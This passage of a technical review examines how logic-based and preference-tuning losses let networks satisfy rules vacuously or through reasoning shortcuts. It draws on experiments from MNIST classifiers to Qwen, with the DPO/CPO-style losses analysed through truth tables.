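| Kleene–Dienes | 75.4 / 80.6 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 72.9 / 0.6 |
| Goguen | 67.3 / 95.5 / 3.0 | 74.8 / 88.7 / 10.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.6 / 97.3 / 4.0 | 76.1 / 87.8 / 6.0 |
| Gödel | 63.5 / 91.3 / 3.0 | 77.7 / 81.6 / 1.2 |

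Reichenbach offers the best compromise between accuracy and rule satisfaction. Goguen and Łukasiewicz satisfied the rules more often but lost 10 to 13 points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. They also ran with much larger weights (λ), so the table does not separate the effect of the conditional from that of the weight.

Flinkow and colleagues chose the weight λ by training at full length with each of fifteen values and keeping the one with the best combined accuracy, which they say takes too much computation for real use. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with λ, and results from short runs did not predict those from long ones. A badly chosen weight could make the Gödel conditional score higher than logics that normally beat it. In the chunking task, Medina Grespan and colleagues found that Łukasiewicz worked best with a weight of about 0.0001 and Goguen with one above 1. Comparing the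 two at any shared weight would mostly show which one that weight suits.

On a third dataset, of German traffic signs, the rule joined several statements with "and", each requiring the network to be nearly certain that a sign did or did not belong to a given group, such as speed limits. The logics differed less here. The network satisfied the rule in 77.3% of cases with DL2, 74.2% with Gödel and 78.4% with Łukasiewicz, compared with 50.0% when trained without the rule. All of them reduced classification accuracy somewhat.

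DL2 guarantees that the loss is zero exactly when the network satisfies the rule. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) objects that this guarantee is of little use because the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the network satisfies the rule. In the class-similarity test, a network satisfies the car rule whenever it gives "car" a probability below 10%, regardless of the probabilities it gives "truck" and "dog".

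*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) scores conditionals in a better way. It reports the share of cases in which the premise's value is above zero, averages satisfaction only over those cases, and leaves the score undefined if there are none. It then compares the result with the score of random relations of the same shape. None of the conditionals it tested this way beat the random baseline by a meaningful margin.

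### When training falsifies the premise

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call the pull towards vacuous satisfaction implication bias. A relaxed conditional has this bias if, even when the premise is already close to false, there is some value of the conclusion at which lowering the premise's truth value further raises that of the whole conditional. The Reichenbach, Łukasiewicz and Kleene–Dienes conditionals all have it. So does Goguen, because w/l grows as l shrinks whenever l exceeds w. The definition is therefore too broad to separate RRHF, which does not reward a joint fall in both probabilities, from unCPO, which does.

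The demonstration uses a small artificial dataset with four clusters: blue circles, green squares, grey stars and red triangles. The network starts out predicting colours correctly. It then trains on shape labels plus one Reichenbach rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". After training, it no longer calls anything blue. Most of the objects are neither blue nor circular, so they already satisfy the rule, but each still adds a small push towards "not blue". Together, these pushes outweigh the few relevant examples. In one run, the network also got shapes wrong, although it had labels for them.

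He and colleagues repair this by changing how much each example counts. An example with a low logical loss either satisfies the rule properly or has a premise that is probably false, so it needs little correction. One version drops all examples whose loss is below a threshold. Another squares each loss, so that the gradient shrinks along with the loss. A third squares only the small losses.

The image experiment tested the repair, the reweighted Reichenbach loss, on equations made of CIFAR-10 images, with the ten classes standing in for the ten digits. Each equation has four images, as in 1 + 5 = 06, and there are 100 rules such as "if the first is 5 and the second is 2, then the third is 0 and the fourth is 7". Each equation makes one rule's premise true and the other 99 false. With one labelled image per class, accuracy was 19.0% for plain Reichenbach, 67.9% for semantic loss and 85.8%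 for the reweighted Reichenbach loss. With eight labelled images per class, plain Reichenbach's accuracy was still only 18.9%.

Plain and reweighted Reichenbach can be compared directly because both used the same conditional and the same λ. The semantic loss figure is harder to interpret. Exact counting over all 100 rules took too much computation, so He and colleagues counted each rule separately and combined the results. For a single rule with four different propositions, the weighted model count equals the Reichenbach value if "and" is a product, so the 49-point gap between the two methods must have another source.

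The outer function is a good candidate explanation. Semantic loss takes −log s of the truth value s, so its slope is twenty times as steep at s = 0.05 as at s = 1. The paper's default fuzzy loss is 1 − log₂(1 + s), and its slope is less than twice as steep between the same two points. Semantic loss therefore already concentrates on clearly violated rules, much as the reweighting does. This explanation remains a guess because the two losses also used different values of λ.

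The gains depend heavily on the rules. On CIFAR-100, the rules only link a class to its broader group ("if shark, then fish"), and knowing that an image shows a fish isn't enough to identify which fish. With one label per class, accuracy was 23.0% without rules, 22.9% with Reichenbach and at most 23.6% with reweighting.

### A six is an upside-down nine

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the labels of all sixes from MNIST and replaced them with the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognize sixes or by no longer classifying the rotated images as nines. The last two columns of the table cover only the sixes.

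| Training | Accuracy, all digits (%) | Premise false (%) | Read as 6 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

About a tenth of the test images are sixes, so a network that classifies the other digits well but gets every six wrong has an accuracy near 90%. Networks trained with semantic loss or DL2 satisfied the rule on more than 90% of the sixes without learning to recognise a six.

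The semantic loss result matters most for preference losses. With one premise and one conclusion, the weighted model count equals the Reichenbach value, so replacing fuzzy logic with exact counting cannot remove the pressure to make the premise false. Van Krieken had already suspected in his thesis that semantic loss shares many of the practical problems of product fuzzy logic.

Li and colleagues write the rule as "the rotated image is not a 9, or the image is a 6" and give each half a loss, S₁ and S₂. A plain "or" would use the smaller loss. If S₁ = 0.8 and S₂ = 0.9, all of the gradient then goes towards "not a 9", and it stays there as S₁ falls. Their combined loss is τS₁ + (1 − τ)S₂, where τ is a dual variable between 0 and 1 that training adjusts along with the network. At τ = 0.5, both halves receive gradient, and training gradually shifts weight towards whichever half is easier to satisfy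 for that kind of image. For an "and", training shifts weight towards the half that is harder to satisfy.

They also replace the fixed λ with a weight estimated from the average remaining cost, so the weight on the rule grows as the network comes closer to satisfying it. The results in the table reflect both changes together.

Once τ has settled, the loss is again the smaller of its two terms, so a network that never classifies a rotated image as a nine would still have a loss of zero. This method and He and colleagues' reweighting both change which solution training finds, but neither rules out the vacuous one. Even the repaired network made the premise false for about half of the sixes, although it classified nearly all of them correctly.

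Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode the same rule by turning a logic program into matrices. A violation makes an auxiliary proposition true, and the loss penalises that proposition. With the auxiliary proposition itself at 0, the penalty is −log min(1, 1 − p + q) for premise p and conclusion q, which is the negative log of the Łukasiewicz conditional. They report that their method significantly reduces vacuous satisfaction. This is compatible with Łukasiewicz logic's poor result on the arithmetic task, because that result came mainly from its "and", whereas here ordinary cross-entropy joins the examples.

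### From classifiers to preference pairs

In all these experiments, the network also trained on labelled examples with an ordinary classification loss, and those labels can make up for a weak formula. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, had language models write the rules for 18 tasks and built those rules into a network's final layer. On one task, two of the generated formulas allowed 1.75 times as many truth assignments as the correct one, yet the F1 score fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the network learned from the data to avoid the extra assignments. On another task, an overly strict formula, which allowed only 2% of the valid assignments, lowered F1 by 0.11.

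"If the loser is valid, so is the winner" is a permissive formula too, and preference tuning may have no labels to compensate for that. The published CPO and ORPO losses include cross-entropy on the winner, which serves a similar purpose, but DPO, IPO and SimPO have no such term. A classifier that stops answering "nine" must give real nines some other answer, which the loss on their labels penalizes. A language model can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and move it to countless other texts that don't appear in the data.

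Other differences make preference tuning look safer. The blue-circle failure depended on the rule not applying to most examples, whereas every preference pair contains a real comparison. The classifier experiments mostly tested bare conditionals, and none tested a conditioning constraint like ORPO's "exactly one answer is valid". Their evidence on vacuous satisfaction therefore applies most directly to unCPO, which is the Reichenbach conditional, and only loosely to CPO and DPO, whose ratios do not reward making both answers less probable.

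The reweighting in He et al. would also work differently on pairs. DPO already gives less weight to pairs that the model orders correctly, but its weight depends only on ratios of probabilities, so it does not reflect whether both answers have become very unlikely. With unCPO and raw probabilities, nearly every long pair starts with a loss close to zero, so a threshold would discard almost the whole dataset.

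## Shortcut solutions under exact probabilistic semantics

Weighted model counting gives logically equivalent formulas the same loss, but it doesn't lead a network to the solution its designers intended. Most formulas have several satisfying assignments, and the semantic loss is zero whenever all the probability lies on those assignments, however it is divided among them.

### Sixteen ways to read two bits

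Suppose a network classifies two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. A fixed rule, exclusive or (XOR), then outputs 1 if the two predicted digits differ and 0 if they match. The training data contain the correct output for each pair of images but no labels for the individual digits.

| Digits shown | Correct output | Readings that produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
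| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |

A network that processes both images together can use either reading in each row, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways of reading the images get every output right, but only one is intended. Marconato and colleagues call the other fifteen reasoning shortcuts, because the network predicts the labels accurately and satisfies the rule while its concepts have the wrong meaning.

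Exact counting gives the correct and reversed readings the same loss. If the network gives probabilities p and q to "the first digit is 1" and "the second digit is 1", the weighted model count of "they differ" is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For images of 1 and 0, in that order, the correct reading (p = 1, q = 0) and the reversed reading (p = 0, q = 1) both have a count of 1, and therefore zero loss. This problem is separate from vacuous satisfaction because XOR has no premise that the network could make false.

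The harm appears when someone reuses the concepts for another task. In the rule for self-driving cars, a pedestrian and a red light both mean "stop", so a network can mistake one for the other without any loss of accuracy. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting that network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

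### When shortcuts exist and what removes them

In 2023 Marconato and three co-authors found a formula for the number of shortcuts, which the later survey restates. Let α be a map from the true concepts g to the concepts the network reports, and let β(g) be the label that the rule derives from g. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of learnable maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

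The subtraction removes the intended map. The formula assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It counts only maps that assign every concept a probability of 0 or 1. Fuzzy logics and weighted model counting all agree with ordinary logic at those values, so the count is the same under each of them, and changing the semantics can't remove any of these shortcuts.

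The survey also restates a 2025 theorem about networks that are less than certain. If the count is zero and the semantics meets a condition called extremality, any network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the right concepts. Roughly, extremality means that a network can't become fully certain of a label by dividing its probability between concepts that imply different labels. Weighted model counting and fuzzy logics built from t-norms both meet the condition.

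The count depends on the rule, the training examples, the loss and the maps the network can learn, and changing any of these can reduce it. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads digits one image at a time and is trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The next table counts the readings that remain if each image can stand for any digit from 0 to 9.

| Training information | Readings that fit | Shortcuts |
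| --- | --- | --- |
| The two sums | 60 | 59 |
| The sums, and the network must be able to redraw each image from its reading | 36 | 35 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
| The sums and the products | 4 | 3 |
| The sums, the products and whether the first digit is larger | 1 | 0 |
| The sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 0 |
| The sums, plus labels for the 4 and the 3 | 1 | 0 |

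Exchanging 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both changes neither the sum nor the product, so three shortcuts remain, although Marconato and colleagues write that sums and products together leave only the intended reading. To remove shortcuts, the second task has to break the symmetry that the first one leaves, as the comparison task does here.

Restricting the architecture can be as effective as adding data. In the XOR example, making the network classify each image separately reduces the number of shortcuts from fifteen to one, which is to classify every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

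These remedies have worked better on toy tasks than on realistic ones. According to the survey, direct supervision of the concepts prevented all shortcuts on digit addition and two visual logic tasks. None of the four strategies it lists as tested on BDD-OIA, a driving dataset, prevented them all, including direct supervision. Supervising concepts can also require many labels, because a sufficiently flexible network may fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong.

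### Models that cannot stay undecided

When the data are consistent with two interpretations, a good model would divide its probability between them. Many neurosymbolic systems can't do this because they give each proposition its own probability and multiply these probabilities, as the truth tables for preference losses do.

Consider a traffic light with the rule "red and green are not both on". If r and g are the probabilities of red and green, the weighted model count is 1 − rg. To represent certainty that exactly one light is on and complete uncertainty about which, a model should give "only red" and "only green" probability 0.5 each. If it treats the two propositions as independent, the closest it can come is r = g = 0.5, which also gives "both on" a probability of 0.25. The count is then 0.75 and the loss 0.29. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives one of the lights a probability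 of 0, although the rule provides no evidence about which light is off.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that, for every formula, an independent model reaches zero semantic loss exactly when the propositions it is certain about are enough to make the formula true. They also prove that these solutions are often disconnected. For digit addition, the solutions are isolated points, so a model can't move gradually from one to another while keeping the loss at zero. Without the independence assumption, the semantic loss is convex in the probabilities of the truth-table rows, but not necessarily in the network's parameters.

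The theorem implies that the unconstrained loss for "if L then W", unCPO, reaches zero only if l = 0 or w = 1. Suppose a model has good reason to think the two answers are equally sound, so that either both are valid or neither is, with probability 0.5 each. This belief fully satisfies the formula, but independent weights reduce it to w = l = 0.5. The count then falls to 0.75, and training pushes the model to fully reject the loser or fully accept the winner.

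*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, connects this to shortcuts. In the XOR task with separately read images, a model shown 1, 0 should divide its probability between the correct reading and the reversed one. To approximate this, an independent model would have to give 0 and 1 equal probability for each image, and it would then get the output right only half the time. Training therefore drives it to full confidence in one reading or the other. According to Marconato and colleagues, the paper proves that for most rules an independent model can't represent uncertainty about its shortcuts.

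Dropping the independence assumption would let a model's probabilities reflect which concepts are uncertain, but it wouldn't remove the shortcuts, since independent and more flexible models can both represent all the deterministic readings. One method, BEARS, averages five to ten networks trained to find different shortcuts. The networks agree on the concepts that the data determine and disagree on the rest.

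In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) object that the bias towards certainty arises because van Krieken and colleagues train only on examples that satisfy the rule. The full semantic loss also uses examples labelled as violations and lowers the formula's probability on them. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires built the traffic light from images of 0 (off) and 1 (on), trained on 3,200 pairs that included violations, and report no such bias in a model with independent lights.

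Counting readings helps to explain their result. With a separate network for each light, eight readings fit the three legal combinations, but only the correct one remains after adding the illegal combination, labelled as a violation. Each image also shows plainly whether its light is on, so a good model had no remaining source of uncertainty. The experiment shows that negative examples can matter a great deal, but it doesn't contradict the theorem about what independent models can represent.

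Their other experiment suggests that a more flexible model may not solve the problem, because training can remove uncertainty that the model is able to represent. They trained a network with one output for each of the four combinations, so it could have divided probability evenly among the three legal ones. Over 20 runs, a single output received most of the probability for every legal input. Zombori and colleagues had already proved for a simple network that whichever acceptable output starts with the highest probability pulls further ahead at each training step.

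### Counting shortcuts with a constraint solver

The number of possible mappings grows too quickly to count shortcuts by hand for a realistic task. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver instead. The solver takes the constraints and the intended mapping, and searches for any other mapping that satisfies the constraints.

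In one of their examples, a network must assign the digits 0 to 3 to four outputs, using each digit once. The first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, and seven of them are shortcuts, because no constraint links the two pairs of outputs. Labeling one output still leaves two possible assignments, so each pair needs a label.

Linking all the outputs isn't always enough either. Suppose each of three outputs must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Then 0, 1, 2 satisfies the constraints, but so do 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Swapping any two digits breaks a constraint, so a designer who checked only for swaps would miss both shortcuts.

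The experiments cover eight benchmark tasks. The solver stopped at 10,000 shortcuts. For the repair, a program repeatedly picked a shortcut and fixed one output that the shortcut got wrong.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use each concept once | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
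| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the repair worked only after fixing every output, which amounts to giving the whole answer. The two failures are puzzling because each step fixes a new output, so the procedure as described should finish within 8 and 21 steps, respectively, but the program failed even with a limit of 100. The counts for the last four tasks come from two to eight artificial examples each, and a full training set could leave fewer shortcuts.

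The solver checked even the largest tasks in about half a second, but Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete in general. This is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is at least as hard, and finding the smallest repair from a given list of labels is NP-hard.

### Trivial satisfaction and wrong concepts

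Takemura and Inoue tested both kinds of failure on the same systems. One test was the task with unlabelled sixes, where a network can satisfy the rule by never classifying a rotated six as a nine. The other was MNIST-Half, where the network is trained only on sums of the digits 0 to 4. The original four sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which leave two shortcuts. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 determines the value of the 2, and therefore of the 3 and the 4, so no shortcut remains. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

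| System | Rotated six not read as 9 | Six read as 6 | Digit accuracy, 4 sums | 5 sums | 7 sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic loss | 100.0 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NeurASP | 98.8 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 77.7 | 92.3 | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

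NeurASP never learned the six but learned nearly all the digits in MNIST-Half once the sums determined them. DeepStochLog did the reverse. Preventing trivial satisfaction therefore does not guarantee that a system avoids wrong concepts, or vice versa.

Semantic loss and DeepProbLog failed to fit the training data at all, so their low scores are evidence of trouble with optimisation, or perhaps with the set-up, and not of reasoning shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue instead conclude that such systems struggle to escape their initial shortcuts. With four sums, both shortcuts classify 0 and 1 correctly and get 2, 3 and 4 wrong, which gives an accuracy of about 41%, the score of NeurASP and the matrix method. Semantic loss scored 19.1%, about what a network gets by labelling every image 0, and such a network violates three of the four sums. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, far below guessing.

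### What pairwise data leave open

This theory was developed for classifiers, but its central point applies even more strongly to preference pairs. A model affects a preference loss only through the probabilities it assigns to the winners and losers in the dataset. Two models that agree on those probabilities therefore have the same loss, whatever probabilities they assign to other responses.

In the brake fluid example, suppose one model gives the winner probability 0.3, the loser 0.1 and the remaining 0.6 to "Yes, it can kill you. Call a poison centre." Another model gives the same 0.3 and 0.1, but puts the 0.6 on "No, and it tastes sweet." Every loss discussed so far, fuzzy or probabilistic, with or without a reference model, has the same value for both models on this pair. A better semantics can't help, because the loss doesn't take the probabilities of responses outside the pair as input.

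The unlisted answers can share up to 1 − w − l of the probability, so a loss that raises w, such as cross-entropy on the winner, leaves less for them. For long answers this hardly matters, because w and l are both tiny even in a well-trained model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible answers of 50 tokens, and a typical dataset compares two of them for each prompt. More comparisons help only if shared answers connect them, as in the puzzle with four outputs. If the data compare A with B and B with C, a loss that sets a target for each ratio, such as IPO, also determines the ratio of A to C. It still does not determine the probability of an answer that appears in no comparison.

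In practice, the answers share the model's parameters, so training on one pair changes the probabilities of others. The direction of the change depends on what the model has learned to associate with winning, and the pairs may not determine this either. The brake fluid winner contains a warning, is longer than the loser and lists symptoms. Suppose all the winners in a dataset differ from their losers in these three ways, and that the model's log ratio for a pair is a + b + c, where a, b and c are the weights it has learned for warnings, length and lists. The weights (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) both give a log ratio of 3 and a CPO loss of 0.05. If a short answer with a warning is compared with a long one without, the first model favours the short answer by 3. The second model relies on length, a cue that preference-tuned models do learn, and favours the long answer by 3.

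A pair in which a short answer with a warning is preferred to a long answer without one would rule out the second set of weights. Like the comparison task in digit addition, it would break a symmetry in the data. Fixing n weights requires at least n pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent, even if every log ratio has a target. Preference data also lack negative examples like those that resolved the traffic light example, because every pair is treated as a case where its formula holds and none is labelled as a case where it fails.

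The counting results don't transfer to preference losses because they require a fixed list of concepts, a true value for each concept and an intended mapping between the two. The three features above are invented, and a real language model could separate winners from losers by any property of a text that it can represent. The propositions in the logical reading can't serve as the concepts either, because the label is only a comparison and so doesn't give a truth value for "the winner is valid". Without an intended mapping, the number of shortcuts is undefined and can't be reduced to zero, and no theorem guarantees that a model with a perfect preference loss has learned what the annotators meant.

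## Preference-tuning runs with altered formulas

If the formula behind a preference loss matters, changing only the formula should change what a language model learns. Richardson and colleagues tested this with four losses that nobody had used before: unCPO, cCPO, cfUNL and qfUNL. All four come from the grid of sixteen losses, and their truth tables predict different movements of the winner's and loser's probabilities.

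### What each truth table predicts

A loss rewards a truth-table row that counts only in the numerator of the loss's ratio, and penalises a row that counts only in the denominator. The last column below gives each loss's value when the model assigns both answers the same probability p.

| Loss | Both valid | Only winner valid | Only loser valid | Neither valid | Loss at w = l = p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
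| CPO | both | rewarded | penalised | not counted | log 2 |
| ORPO | not counted | rewarded | penalised | not counted | log 2 |
| qfUNL | not counted | rewarded | penalised | both | log 2 |
| cCPO | rewarded | rewarded | penalised | not counted | log(2 − p) |
| cfUNL | not counted | rewarded | penalised | rewarded | log(1 + p) |
| unCPO | rewarded | rewarded | penalised | rewarded | −log(1 − p + p²) |

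When both answers have the same probability p, the CPO, ORPO and qfUNL losses stay at log 2 ≈ 0.69 whatever p is, so they don't push the two probabilities up or down together. The cCPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1, so it should keep both answers probable. The cfUNL loss falls from 0.69 to 0 as p drops from 1 to 0, so it should make both improbable.

unCPO rewards both outcomes. Its loss peaks at 0.29 when p is one half and falls towards 0 on either side, so the prediction depends on where training starts. A small model's length-normalised scores on long answers are probably below one half, in which case unCPO should also drive both probabilities down.

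None of the six losses lowers the winner's probability directly. The next table uses the earlier length-normalised pair, with w = 0.37 and l = 0.33. A push is the gradient with its sign reversed, so a positive push raises the log probability.

| Loss | Push on log w | Push on log l | Loss | Loss after both scores shrink a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | +0.48 | −0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
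| ORPO | +0.73 | −0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| qfUNL | +0.28 | −0.24 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| cCPO | +0.58 | −0.36 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| cfUNL | +0.14 | −0.36 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| unCPO | +0.16 | −0.27 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

The winner's log probability can still fall, because the two answers share the model's parameters. Suppose that any step that changes one answer's log probability by 1 also changes the other's by c, where c is between 0 and 1. Under cfUNL, the winner's log probability then changes in proportion to 0.14 − 0.36c, so it falls once c exceeds about 0.4. Under unCPO, it falls once c exceeds about 0.6. Under CPO, the change is proportional to 0.48(1 − c), so it never falls. Under cCPO, the loser's log probability rises along with the winner's once c exceeds about 0.6. c could easily be large, because the winner and loser answer the same prompt, often in similar words.

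So the truth table says which joint movements improve the loss, and the overlap between the answers decides whether training makes them.

### Rewarding a joint fall and permitting one

CPO does not count the "neither valid" case, so its loss stays the same when w and l shrink by the same factor. This means CPO permits both to fall together, whereas unCPO, which has the same core formula, rewards it. DPO also permits this without rewarding it, because none of the seven rows it counts has both answers invalid under the tuned model.

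Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property of DPO likelihood underdetermination. They also argue that the probabilities of both answers will tend to fall, because pretraining or supervised fine-tuning makes both far more probable than meaningless text, and forgetting some of that training reverses part of the increase. Once the winner's lead is wide, DPO's gradient is too close to zero to raise them again. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem as a single equation with two unknown probabilities. The solutions form a line, and both probabilities can approach 0 along it while the loss stays at its minimum.

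The truth tables for CPO and DPO permit the winner's probability to fall but don't reward it, so they are compatible with either a fall or a rise. cfUNL does reward a fall, which makes its prediction much stronger, and a sustained rise in both probabilities would count against the logical reading. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of their unconstrained losses could help to explain likelihood displacement under DPO. Their truth tables limit this explanation, because DPO gains nothing from making both answers invalid. Something other than vacuous satisfaction must therefore push the winner's probability down under DPO.

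### The Qwen-0.5B runs

Richardson and colleagues started from a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that already had some instruction tuning. They trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, with β = 1, length normalisation and a weighted cross-entropy term on the winning answer. They then looked at how the log probabilities moved and how good the generated answers were.

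The log-probability runs used a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁶, three epochs and a cross-entropy weight of only 0.01, to bring out extreme behaviour. unCPO and cfUNL drove the probabilities of both winner and loser towards zero, on training and evaluation data alike. Another loss kept both probabilities high. The paper calls this loss cfUNL too, which must be an error, because the same loss can't have done both in these runs. The intended name is almost certainly cCPO. In the paper's truth tables, cfUNL does not count "both valid", and cCPO is the loss that rewards this row without also rewarding "neither valid".

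With that correction, the curves match the predictions. The test is fair because a cross-entropy term and a direct push both acted to raise the winner's probability, yet it still fell under the two losses that reward lowering the winner and loser together. Richardson and colleagues add that existing losses such as CPO lie between the extremes and seem less prone to extreme behavior.

To compare answer quality, they tuned the learning rate, number of epochs, batch size and cross-entropy weight separately for each loss. A reward model with 1.8 billion parameters scored the answers on about 1,300 held-out prompts, and they kept the settings with the highest average score. The same reward model then compared each new model with the CPO model on about 2,000 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the new model's answer scored at least as high as the CPO model's, with the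 spread over three generation seeds.

| Subset of UltraFeedback | cCPO | qfUNL | cfUNL | unCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 52.0 ± 0.6 | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 46.1 ± 0.4 | 46.0 ± 0.2 |
| Evol-Instruct (complex instructions) | 50.7 ± 0.5 | 45.3 ± 1.9 | 46.1 ± 2.2 | 45.8 ± 0.3 |
| FalseQA (questions with false premises) | 50.2 ± 0.7 | 34.7 ± 6.3 | 51.6 ± 2.9 | 52.1 ± 3.0 |
| FLAN (standard language tasks) | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 57.9 ± 1.2 | 46.4 ± 1.7 | 45.7 ± 0.6 |
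| ShareGPT (user conversations) | 47.2 ± 1.8 | 46.8 ± 2.4 | 46.2 ± 1.2 | 46.2 ± 2.1 |
| UltraChat (synthetic dialogues) | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 41.3 ± 1.4 | 44.1 ± 1.0 | 44.8 ± 2.1 |

The two losses that reward "neither valid" come last overall, as Richardson and colleagues expected. The gap is smaller than the log-probability curves might suggest, perhaps because the win rates come from different runs. The search could choose a cross-entropy weight as high as 1, and settings that kept the answers readable would have scored higher under the reward model.

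I would put more trust in the two low scores than in cCPO's apparent win, because the comparison counts ties as wins for the new loss. Two equally good models that tie on 4% of prompts would each score 52% against the other, which is cCPO's result. Ties can only have raised the low scores. For example, unCPO's win rate of 46.0% means that CPO scored strictly higher on 54% of prompts. The choice of test prompts also adds sampling error of up to about 1.1 points, which the three generation seeds do not capture. Richardson and colleagues claim only that cCPO is competitive with CPO.

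The seeds change only how a finished model samples its answers, so they also leave out variation between training runs. A larger comparison shows that this variation can be substantial. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, including CPO and ORPO, using five seeds for each. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, plain DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, but no variant beat DPO significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

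At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first among the five methods tested, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. A ranking of losses on one 0.5-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence of their ranking on a larger one. The prediction about log probabilities should transfer better, because it follows from the form of the loss whenever the answers overlap.

The experiment covers only four of the twelve new losses in the grid and includes no altered version of DPO. No one seems to have published a replication of those four on a larger model.

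### Tests of nearby formulas on larger models

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight preference losses under a common training procedure, though the study was not designed to test the logic. One of the losses was ASFT, whose comparative part is the unlikelihood baseline. This baseline penalises "both valid" and "neither valid", the two rows that ORPO leaves out.

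Penalising "neither valid" did not help an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, though it should have if vacuous satisfaction were the main danger. With β = 1 and no extra cross-entropy term, ORPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to instructions, compared with 23.4% for DPO and 16.4% for ASFT. Tuning β improved ASFT more than ORPO, but ASFT still scored lower.

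Gorbatovski and colleagues think ORPO, DPO, IPO and SimPO do well because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves these losses unchanged. A loss such as ASFT keeps pushing winners' scores up and losers' scores down even on easy pairs, which they think uses capacity that harder pairs need. If they are right, the property that lets both scores fall together is also a reason the other four losses work. But this benefit may depend on a good starting point. When they cut the supervised fine-tuning data to 3%, ASFT overtook both ORPO and SimPO.

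Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, studied what happens when training pushes much harder. Their main loss is the comparative part of CPO with length normalisation and β = 0.12, and in many runs they extended it from pairs to ranked lists of four answers. They trained 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 of the models collapsed into repeating one token or the forms of one word.

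A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on lists of driving decisions, gave the best answer the highest score on 99.5% of unseen lists. However, 96% of the samples it generated were degenerate, mostly repetitions of the fragment "textt".

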